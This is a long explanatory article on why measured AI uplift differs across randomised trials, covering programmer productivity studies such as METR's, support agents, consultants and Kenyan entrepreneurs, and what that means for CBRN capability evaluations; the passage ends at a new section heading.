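# Why measured AI uplift varies so much between users, and what that means for capability evaluations

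## What AI uplift is and how it is measured

AI uplift is the change in a person's performance caused by access to artificial intelligence, compared with similar people who don't have it. Economists and employers study it to learn how much more work people get done with AI. AI developers and governments want to know whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack that they could not manage alone. Much of the evidence comes from randomised controlled trials (RCTs), in which participants are randomly assigned to do the same work with or without AI.

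The results of those trials vary widely. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on difficult biology questions as beginners with only the internet. AI has improved a great deal since early 2025, which may explain some of the gap. But the two figures also describe different people doing different work, and one compares time taken while the other compares accuracy.

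### The four parts of the comparison

An uplift figure is a comparison that depends on who the users are, what they are trying to do, which AI they have, and what they would use instead. Changing any one of these can change the figure for the same model.

Measured uplift depends partly on which users are studied. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI helps non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, and they defined "non-expert". Participants in the biological part needed at least one college-level course in a field such as microbiology or genetics, and could have started a biology degree but not finished one. The nuclear part had no minimum requirement. A study of graduates, or of people who had never studied science, would have answered a different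 question. Users' skill with AI matters too. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. One of them, at an AI company, expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but possibly a lot for the same person after six months of learning.

An uplift study may measure a narrower task than it appears to. Gupta and colleagues distinguished help with writing a plan from scratch (generative uplift) from help with improving an existing plan (revisionist uplift), and estimated each separately. On misuse, an expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that researchers have to pick one route to a harmful result to study, and that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

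"Which AI" includes the model, its scaffolding and its safety filters. Scaffolding is the software, tools and set procedures around a model, and it determines whether the model can run code or search a person's files. A company can change the scaffolding or the safety filters in the middle of a study. One interviewee recalled planning an experiment around models that could run code and install software, then seeing the same model refuse far more often after an update.

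Measured uplift also depends on what the AI is compared with. Gupta and colleagues define uplift as the gain over public tools such as a search engine, so help that people could already find online does not count. Becker and colleagues let programmers in the no-AI condition use search engines, some of which now use AI, but ruled out autocomplete that runs on an LLM. People working without AI in such studies still have other tools. As one interviewee pointed out, programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The tools used for comparison also change over time. If evaluators compare each new model with the AI tools already available, each gain can look small while the total grows large, which another interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem.

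The word "uplift" can mislead because it suggests improvement, and the effect it describes can be negative. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral "treatment effect", but "uplift" is still in use. The guidelines also call for any claim about uplift to name the population and task, the AI access, the human outcome, the counterfactual (what people would have had otherwise) and the period of the study.

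Safety evaluators could avoid much of this work by testing the model on its own with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that they can rerun on every new model. But a high AI-alone result, the model's score without a human participant, doesn't show whether a person can get the same answers out of the model and use them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), who ran a laboratory trial with novices, add in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that benchmarks miss the hands-on skill such work requires. Several developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Gupta and colleagues read these policies as depending largely on whether a model gives non-experts a material gain, and an AI-alone result cannot settle that question.

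### How a trial isolates the effect of AI

No one can do the same task for the first time both with and without AI, so researchers compare groups. In random assignment, chance decides who has AI, and those without it form the control group. If participants chose for themselves, the keenest might pick AI, and researchers could not separate the effect of the tool from the effect of keenness. Random assignment tends to balance the groups on such traits, including ones that nobody thought to measure. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a reporting guideline for medical trials, makes clear that the groups may still start out somewhat unequal by chance. Researchers can also randomise tasks instead of people. Becker and colleagues did this, so the same programmers worked on some tasks with AI and on others without.

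Random assignment does not prevent selection effects, which are distortions that arise because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. When METR, the AI evaluation organisation behind the programmers' trial, later ran another experiment, many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks this probably made the measured speedup too small. Another problem, which drug trials mostly avoid, is that participants in the control group can get the treatment on their own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that they can open a commercial chatbot after hours, and that bonuses for good results give them a motive.

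A trial usually measures the average effect, which is the difference between the mean results of the AI group and the control group. If people with AI score 60 on average and people without it score 50, the average effect is 10 points. Everyone may have gained 10 points, or half may have gained 20 and the rest nothing. A feature of the user, task or tool that makes the effect larger or smaller, such as the user's experience, is called a moderator. The average normally covers everyone who had access to AI, whether or not they used it. Becker and colleagues, for example, let programmers work without AI when they expected no help from it. An average that includes non-users is useful to an employer buying licences for a whole department, but someone asking what AI can do for a determined user may want a different figure.

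Each average comes from a limited number of people, so another sample would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* explains that if researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. The interval for Zhang's fourfold gain runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which is wide but leaves little doubt that AI helped. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it completed the main sequence of tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This range is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI had no effect.

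### How the choice of measure changes the headline

Suppose AI cuts a task from 10 hours to 8. That is 20% less time. It is also a 1.25-fold speedup, because in the 40 hours that used to cover four tasks the worker now finishes five. Becker and colleagues use the change in time, and define their result as

S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

so that −20% means a fifth less time and +100% means twice as long. They concede in a footnote that "speedup" and "slowdown" properly describe rates and that they use the words loosely. For small effects this hardly matters. For large ones it does: 90% less time is a tenfold speedup and 95% less time is a twentyfold one, though on a ten-hour task the difference between them is half an hour.

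Success rates have the same ambiguity. A rise from 5% to 10% is a doubling, or a gain of 5 percentage points. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends reporting both, partly because clinicians and lay people tend to overestimate an effect presented only as a ratio. For misuse, a gain of 5 percentage points means 50 more successes per 1,000 attempts. The control group's score also limits how large the ratio can be. A group that already gets 30% of its answers right cannot improve fourfold, so a fourfold gain in accuracy can only appear where the control group scored 25% or less.

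The choice of scale even affects who seems to gain most. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which one group goes from 5 to 10 and another from 15 to 20. Both gain 5, but the first group doubles its result while the second improves by a third. If the groups are beginners and veterans, the effect varies with experience when measured as a ratio but not as a difference. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that when treatment and experience both affect the outcome, the effect must vary with experience on at least one of the two scales. A claim that AI helps beginners most should therefore say which scale it uses. Medical researchers have not settled on one scale either. Andersen (2021), in *Absolute vs. relative effects*, examined 28 trials with yes-or-no outcomes from a leading medical journal. Seventeen compared their subgroups by ratios,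 nine by differences, and one by both.

Time saved, quality, completion and accuracy are even harder to compare, because there is no fixed way to convert one into another. In a single trial by Hong and colleagues, slightly fewer people with AI completed the main sequence, yet the AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Whether AI helped depends on which of these results the reader cares about. Someone scoring a report that arrives sooner but is slightly worse has to decide how many hours the drop in quality is worth, and an advertising agency and a hospital would decide differently. Measuring completion also requires a judgment about what counts as complete, and if almost nobody gets that far, the completion rate doesn't show how much progress people made. Statisticians can remove the units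 by dividing each effect by the spread of scores among participants, but then the same gain looks bigger in a group of similar people than in a mixed one.

Uplift measured in time alone can still have several values, because people change which tasks they do when AI speeds some of them up. METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, imagines an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (code changes submitted for review), at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. But the engineer now fills the day with four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, so uplift on the new mix of tasks is 50%. The increase in the value of the work is between these two figures and depends on how well extra pull requests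 substitute for documents. A larger speedup widens the gap. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, and value rises by 124% under one simple assumption about what the work is worth.

People's own estimates show the same gap. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR has doubts about the size of all these estimates, but they show that reported uplift depends heavily on whether people are asked about speed or value.

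### Differences between studies, between people, and by chance

Variation in measured uplift raises three questions that need different evidence: why results differ between studies, why they differ between people within a study, and how much of each difference is due to chance.

Results differ between studies because the studies use different users, tasks, AI tools, alternatives or measures, and usually several of these change at once. The programmers who slowed down knew their own projects thoroughly, while the biology novices faced problems outside their training. Nobody can tell from those two results alone whether expertise, the task or the model caused the difference.

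Within one study, everyone can face the same task with the same alternative to AI, so moderators are easier to isolate. The sound method is to estimate the effect of AI separately in, say, novices and experts, and then test whether the two effects differ. A common mistake is to infer a difference because the effect is statistically significant in one group but not the other, when the second group may have been too small. Detecting a difference between groups takes far more participants than detecting an average effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the example of a study large enough to detect a moderate average effect but with only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible gap between novices and experts. Hong and colleagues found no moderators of success at growing cells among the traits they checked, which included experience with biology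 and with AI. Their study had 153 participants, most of them novices, so this is weak evidence that experience does not matter.

Chance can create differences both between studies and between people. Confidence intervals give a rough idea of whether it explains a difference between studies. The interval for Zhang's accuracy ratio starts at 2.63 and the one for the laboratory completion ratio ends at 2.62, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though the two ratios measure different things. It is easier to mistake chance for a real difference when comparing people. One participant with AI may do very well and another may fail, but both might have done the same without it. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials*, a review of nutrition research, notes that results can vary considerably even when a treatment has the same true effect on everyone. To learn how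 much AI helps one person, researchers would have to observe that person working repeatedly with and without it, in random order, much as *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* proposes for patients. When each participant works under only one condition, researchers can at best check whether scores vary much more in one group than in the other.

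## Programmers: from large speedups to a slowdown

Randomised trials of AI coding tools between 2022 and 2025 found effects ranging from 56% less time on a task to 19% more. The slowdown came with newer and more capable AI than the large speedup did, so weak early models don't explain it. The trials differed in the code people worked on, how well they knew it, and how the researchers counted output.

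### Early trials of GitHub Copilot

The largest gain came from a short exercise. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers in mid-2022 to write a simple HTTP server, a program that answers a browser's requests for web pages. They gave a random 45 access to GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as the programmer typed. The other 50 could use web search and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Everyone started from the same template, and the work counted as finished once it passed twelve automated tests. Pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on speed. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8% (interval 21% to 89%).

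The exercise probably made Copilot look more useful than it usually is. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server is likely to resemble much of the models' training data, and the programmers were writing almost from scratch. The averages also leave out 10 people with Copilot and 15 without it who did not complete both the task and the follow-up survey, so the remaining groups may differ despite random assignment. Peng and colleagues, some of whom worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, did not assess the quality of the code.

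Gains looked smaller when companies tried Copilot on everyday work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture offered Copilot to a random subset of developers and withheld it from the rest for months. The manufacturer gave it to everyone but randomised the dates, so some teams had it six weeks before others. Using Copilot raised the number of pull requests each developer completed per week by an estimated 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero.

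The 26% effect applies to developers who took up Copilot because their employer offered it, and many did not take it up. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers with an offer signed up in the first two weeks. Over the first 29 weeks, those with an offer completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group, whether or not they used the tool. Dividing that figure by the difference in take-up between the two groups gives an effect of 22% per user. Neither estimate is statistically significant, because the method becomes very imprecise when few people use the tool they are offered. Microsoft then had to end its experiment early because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and began asking for them.

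The number of pull requests is an imperfect measure of work. Becker and colleagues object that AI could lead people to split the same change into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues expect the size of a pull request to stay fairly stable within one organisation. At Microsoft, the approval rate for pull requests rose by about 10% after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the success rate of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by 17%.

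On a common scale, Copilot users in the web-server exercise did about 2.3 times as much work per hour, and those in the company experiments did 1.26 times as much per week. Cui and colleagues suggest the effect may have been smaller at work because Copilot suits some coding tasks less well, and because developers spend only part of their time coding and may not use all the time they save to write more code.

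In both studies the less experienced programmers appeared to gain more. At Microsoft the estimated increase was 39% for newer staff and 13% for longer-serving staff, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and the corresponding result in the freelancers' trial was not significant at the conventional level either. The pattern was still a good reason to look more closely at experienced programmers, which Becker and colleagues did next.

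### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The average project had 1.1 million lines of code, and the average developer had worked on theirs for five years. Each developer listed real work that needed doing, such as fixing bugs and adding features, split into tasks of up to about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Because the tasks were defined first, developers could not appear more productive just by writing more code or opening more pull requests.

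The developers earned $150 an hour, usually recorded their screens, and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available in early 2025.

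Some tasks take minutes and others take hours, and that variation can hide the effect of AI. The researchers therefore used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty. Their model was

log T = α + βA + δ log F

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 for tasks with AI allowed and 0 for the others, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. This came to 19% more time, with an interval from 2% to 39%. A plain comparison of average times gives 34% more, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts that developers made before the coin flip.

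The interval only just excludes zero, and an alternative calculation that accounts for the small number of developers sampled makes it somewhat wider. The slowdown held up in other checks. Where the researchers could compare screen recordings with the developers' own time reports, the two gave nearly the same result, 25% and 24%. Developers used AI in only 3 of the 54 no-AI recordings that the researchers examined. About three quarters of the developers appeared slower with AI, although each developer's estimate rests on a handful of tasks.

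The developers did not notice that they were slower. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%. People can also underestimate the benefit. The freelancers in the web-server exercise estimated on average that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the gain Peng and colleagues measured. Self-reported speedups are therefore unreliable, and researchers cannot correct them by subtracting a standard amount.

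Developers were better at ranking tasks by how much time AI would save than at judging its overall effect. AI did not slow them down on the one-third of tasks where they had forecast the largest savings.

### Why AI slowed these developers

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. The trial was too small to test each explanation separately, so they present these findings as suggestive.

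One of the five factors is overoptimism. Using AI was optional, so developers could have avoided the slowdown by working without it, but people who believe they are going faster have no reason to stop. Some may also have accepted a slower pace in exchange for easier work. After the study ended, 69% kept using Cursor, but the developers disagreed on whether AI made the work less effortful.

The evidence is better for familiarity with the code, because that varied within the trial. Developers rated in advance how much experience they had with each task's type of work. AI slowed them down more on the types they knew well and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. Becker and colleagues collected these ratings only for the later half of the tasks, and they call the evidence moderate. The developers' comments fit the pattern. One who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run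 automatically when a programmer saves or shares code) thought that task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said that no agent could beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of a project.

The effect of project size is harder to isolate because all the projects were large. Several developers complained that AI edited unrelated parts of a file or project, and that they then had to find and undo those edits. Becker and colleagues also note that people in earlier trials, who started with little or no existing code, did speed up. Those trials also differed in their people, tasks and models, so the comparison is weak evidence that size caused the difference in results.

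Developers lost time to unreliable AI output, and the researchers could measure part of this loss. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code changes Cursor generated. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. On the recorded tasks with AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it.

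Some of the errors came from the model lacking context that nobody had written down. One developer knew that a line had to stay for compatibility with older versions in an unusual case. The model had no way to know this, and explaining every such case would have taken the developer a long time. People who have spent five years on a project have a lot of this knowledge, which makes them faster on their own and makes AI less useful to them.

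One participant was the only active maintainer of a project that reproduces much of a web browser in about a million lines of code. The maintainer later described 19 tasks from the trial, nine of them done with AI. A batch of tests that should have taken an hour took more than four. The agent did not pick up the style of the existing tests, even with many examples in neighbouring folders. When the maintainer asked for code that followed a current web standard, the models tended to reproduce older or incorrect versions of it, and one kept adding a constant that the standard does not contain. The maintainer's estimates for tasks without AI were also wrong, some too high and some too low, so the maintainer did not treat any single overrun as proof that AI had slowed the work.

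The same account suggests why the slowdown was hard to notice. Trying to get the agent to do everything with as little help as possible made repetitive work feel like a game, which was more engaging than typing similar code again and again. The maintainer saw how many hours had gone into false starts only when rereading notes from the time.

Some critics blamed the slowdown on lack of practice, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues consider it unclear whether this contributed. AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as the others, and the slowdown did not shrink noticeably over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer thought to have more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that enough practice might eventually help. After publication, however, a second developer told the researchers that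 they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. AI had slowed that developer down, and with both included the estimated effect for experienced users is roughly zero, though two people are too few to settle the question. The browser maintainer, who had little experience with coding agents, doubted that practice was the main problem, because the agent was easy to learn.

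The trial also left open how much the results would have improved with better elicitation, the effort and skill spent on getting a model's best performance. In normal use, Cursor had the models generate no more than a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Nobody in the trial ran many attempts at the same task and used another model to pick the best. Becker and colleagues accept that such methods might have produced a speedup even with the models of early 2025.

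### The late-2025 rerun

In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment with newer tools. By then, many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The ten developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits, some of whom worked on smaller and younger projects, took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

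METR (2026) writes the first of these results as a "speedup of -18%", where the minus sign again means less time. The commentary *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) responds to posts claiming that METR had now shown an 18% productivity boost. METR did not claim that. Both intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how AI was affecting developers' productivity.

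The main problem was selection bias. Some developers declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on six of them and by 60% on the other four, an average saving of 27%. If the developer keeps those four out of the experiment, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%. Randomising the remaining six tasks does not correct this bias, and adding more developers who behave the same way only makes the biased estimate more precise.

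METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. This probably put off some developers who would have agreed to work without AI at the higher rate, so the refusals don't only reflect how much developers had come to depend on AI. After randomisation, some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, the average time without AI would be too short, which would again hide some of the benefit of AI.

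Agents made it hard even to tell how long a task took. A developer might give an agent a job, work on something unrelated for 40 minutes, and come back to check the result. Those 40 minutes could count towards the first task, the second or both, and some participants told METR they struggled to report their time. The 2025 trial had mostly avoided this problem because its participants seldom worked with several agents at once. The browser maintainer later wrote that it would have been better to run all nine AI tasks in parallel and review each agent's work in turn.

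METR thinks there is a limit to how far the measured speedup falls short of the true one, because the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority. It also thinks, partly from conversations with participants, that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before. The shift from 19% more time with AI to 18% less also suggests this, but it compares 16 developers with the ten of them who agreed to return. Selection may have affected the first trial too. Becker and colleagues saw no sign of it while recruiting, but one participant later said they probably wouldn't join another such study because they did not want to give up AI on half their work.

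### Differences between tasks and developers

METR published the data from the rerun, and *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used them to look for variation that the averages might hide. Across the whole sample, AI reduced the time per task by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

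This fits the earlier trial, in which developers could also tell roughly where AI would help more. It also makes METR's worry about selection more plausible, because people who can recognise the best tasks for AI can hold those tasks back. But the split between 12% and 5% is less reliable than it looks. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation, deliberately favouring one that produced a larger difference, and reported no confidence intervals. A task on which AI could save an hour must also be fairly long, so task length could explain the difference just as well as suitability for AI.

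To compare developers, TFD fitted a model that estimates the average effect and each developer's deviation from it. The average reduction was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. Nobody in METR's data came close to the severalfold gains that some developers report, but those who benefit most may not have taken part. Chance also accounts for some of the apparent difference between developers.

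TFD also made a rough allowance for the missing work. If half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and the missing ones resemble the high end of those observed, the reduction in time would be about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to lean towards a large effect, and warns that no calculation can fully correct for people and tasks that are not in the data. If the missing tasks, like the one that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI, are more extreme than any that developers submitted, even 20% could be too low.

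### Measuring programmers who will not give up AI

The obvious fixes have drawbacks. METR could assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but more people would refuse to take part because half the participants would lose AI altogether. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to join. Researchers could also go back to giving everyone the same task, as in the web-server exercise, but they would lose the realism of letting developers bring their own work.

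In November 2026 METR tried a version of the fixed task in which nobody has to work without AI. The pilot study, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes an AI model, meaning it trains an existing model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Participants had no tasks to hold back and no reason to refuse on principle, so the design removes the two worst problems of the rerun. However, it measures only the gain from one model to the next on a single task. Without a group that has no AI, it cannot show how much either model helps compared with working alone.

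Surveys don't need a control group, but they rely on people's own estimates, which can differ from measured speed. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied the value of their work in March 2025 by 1.3. During the same months, the developers in the trial were taking longer with AI while believing it sped them up. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, estimated smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

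In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Depending on the person, the estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times what the staff actually spent, and running more agents at once may have contributed to the higher figures. The researcher who did the analysis regards these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the real productivity gain is substantially lower. The transcripts only include work that people chose to give to Claude Code, so the tasks best suited to AI are included and many others are missing, which is the opposite of the selection in the rerun.

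Even an accurate measure of one programmer's speed would leave out what happens to the code afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared how work changed at 718 companies as they adopted AI tools at different times. The companies chose when to adopt, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial, but it covers far more ordinary work. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise in proportion. With agents, the delay was in code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

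## Call-centre agents, consultants and small-business owners

In the Copilot trials, less experienced programmers appeared to gain more from AI, but the difference could have been chance. Studies of other jobs found clearer differences, though not all in the same direction. AI helped the weakest customer-support agents most and the best hardly at all. Among small-business owners in Kenya, weak performers did worse with AI, while strong ones may have done better. One likely reason is that a support agent could send a suggested reply almost unchanged, while a business owner had to decide which advice was worth following.

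### Customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large business-software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small-business owners in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of which went on working out the customer's problem. From late 2020 the company gave some agents an AI tool that followed the conversation and suggested replies and links to internal documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

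Apart from a pilot with about 50 people, the company did not randomise who got the tool. Managers chose which agents to train and when, within a limited budget. The researchers therefore compared the change in each agent's output after getting the tool with the change among agents who did not have it in the same months. Their model was

y_it = δ_t + α_i + βAI_it + γX_it + ε_it

where y_it is the number of issues that agent i resolved per hour in month t, and AI_it is 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before. The other terms allow for events that affected everyone that month (δ), the agent's usual level (α), time in the job (X) and unexplained variation (ε). The effect of the tool is β.

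The AI tool increased the number of issues agents resolved by an estimated 0.30 per hour, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97. An estimate that ignored differences between individual agents put the increase at 24%. Agents who received the tool were resolving 2.0 issues an hour before they got it, compared with 1.7 for those who never did, so a simple comparison would have attributed some of that existing difference to the AI. The method still assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool, and random assignment would have made that assumption safer. The pilot gave similar results, but the researchers had no record of its control group and had to use all the other agents for comparison.

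Brynjolfsson and colleagues also ranked agents by their earlier speed, resolution rate and customer ratings. The lowest fifth resolved 0.5 more issues per hour with AI, a gain of 36%. The top fifth showed no significant change in issues per hour, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. The weaker agents therefore gained more in both issues per hour and percentage terms. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 issues per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt how top support agents work.

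The proposed explanation is that the tool spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. Its developer further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on the company's own chats, giving extra weight to those by top performers. For example, good agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, and a model can learn that habit from chats without anyone writing it down as a rule. New agents would learn from the tool's suggestions, but top agents would mostly see something similar to what they already did. Top agents may also have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies.

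Some of the evidence supports this. With AI, the similarity between low-skill and high-skill agents' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and low-skill agents changed their writing more. The researchers call this result suggestive, because changes in what customers asked about could also have affected the text. During outages, agents who had used the tool for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely from the start. They seem to have learned from the tool, though outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

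The benefit also depended on how common the problem was. AI shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, such as payroll and account access, 14% for moderately rare topics, and 11% for the rarest. Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, so good advice on that adds little. For very unusual questions, the tool had few past chats to learn from. AI helped most where it could provide knowledge the agent lacked, which was not necessarily where it performed best on its own.

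### Consultants on two kinds of task

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI's effect depends on the task. The study, first released in September 2023, used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. It randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group staff to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts.

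About half of the consultants planned the launch of a new shoe, in 18 steps that included proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. Three graders scored each answer from 1 to 10. The average score was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 (30% higher) and 5.9 with both GPT-4 and the prompt training (34% higher). Consultants with AI also completed 12% more steps and reached the last one about 25% sooner.

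The researchers chose these tasks after checking that GPT-4 could produce useful answers from simple prompts. The gains therefore apply to work that suits the model, and a random sample of consulting work might show smaller ones. The gains also depended on how the work was graded, and were only 12% and 14% when design students rated each shoe idea separately for creativity.

The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They worked from a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone gave it only the instructions and the documents.

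Without AI, 84% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 71% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the prompt training. Across both AI groups, accuracy was 19 percentage points lower than without AI. The evidence that the training lowered accuracy further is weak (p = 0.08), though it may have made people rely on the model more. Consultants with AI also finished 18% to 30% sooner. Graders who did not know the right answer found their recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong, so a client would have had less reason to suspect a mistake.

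Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven pattern a "jagged technological frontier". A model can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a professional, and people often can't tell in advance which is which. The study's evidence of harm comes from a single task that the researchers designed to cause it. This evidence shows that AI can make skilled people less accurate at their own kind of work, but not how often this happens.

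### Small-business owners in Kenya

Business owners make many open-ended decisions whose results may take months to appear. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The researchers gave a random group access to a GPT-4 business assistant and measured revenues and profits.

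The researchers could not distinguish the assistant's average effect from zero. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the final version of the paper, reports that the assistant made results nearly 10% worse for owners whose businesses had been doing badly, and may have made them over 15% better for those whose businesses had been doing well. An earlier version put the loss at about 8%. If the two groups were the same size, a 10% loss and a 15% gain would average to a 2.5% gain, which is hard to detect because small firms' profits vary so much.

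Strong and weak performers asked the assistant similar questions and received similar advice. What differed, according to Otis and colleagues, was which advice they acted on. A simple calculation shows how this could help one owner and harm another. Suppose that a good idea raises profit by G, a bad one lowers it by L, and an owner has a probability p of picking a good one. The expected effect of acting on one idea is

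pG − (1 − p)L

If a good choice gains 20% and a bad one loses 20%, an owner who chooses well 70% of the time gains 8% on average, while one who chooses well 40% of the time loses 4%. This could happen even if both chose from the same list. Without the assistant, the second owner might have changed nothing and avoided the loss.

The experiment randomised access to the assistant, but owners chose which suggestions to follow. Successful owners may also have had more money or skill to carry out an idea. The evidence that AI affected the two groups differently is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it did.

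### People with more and less education in Argentina

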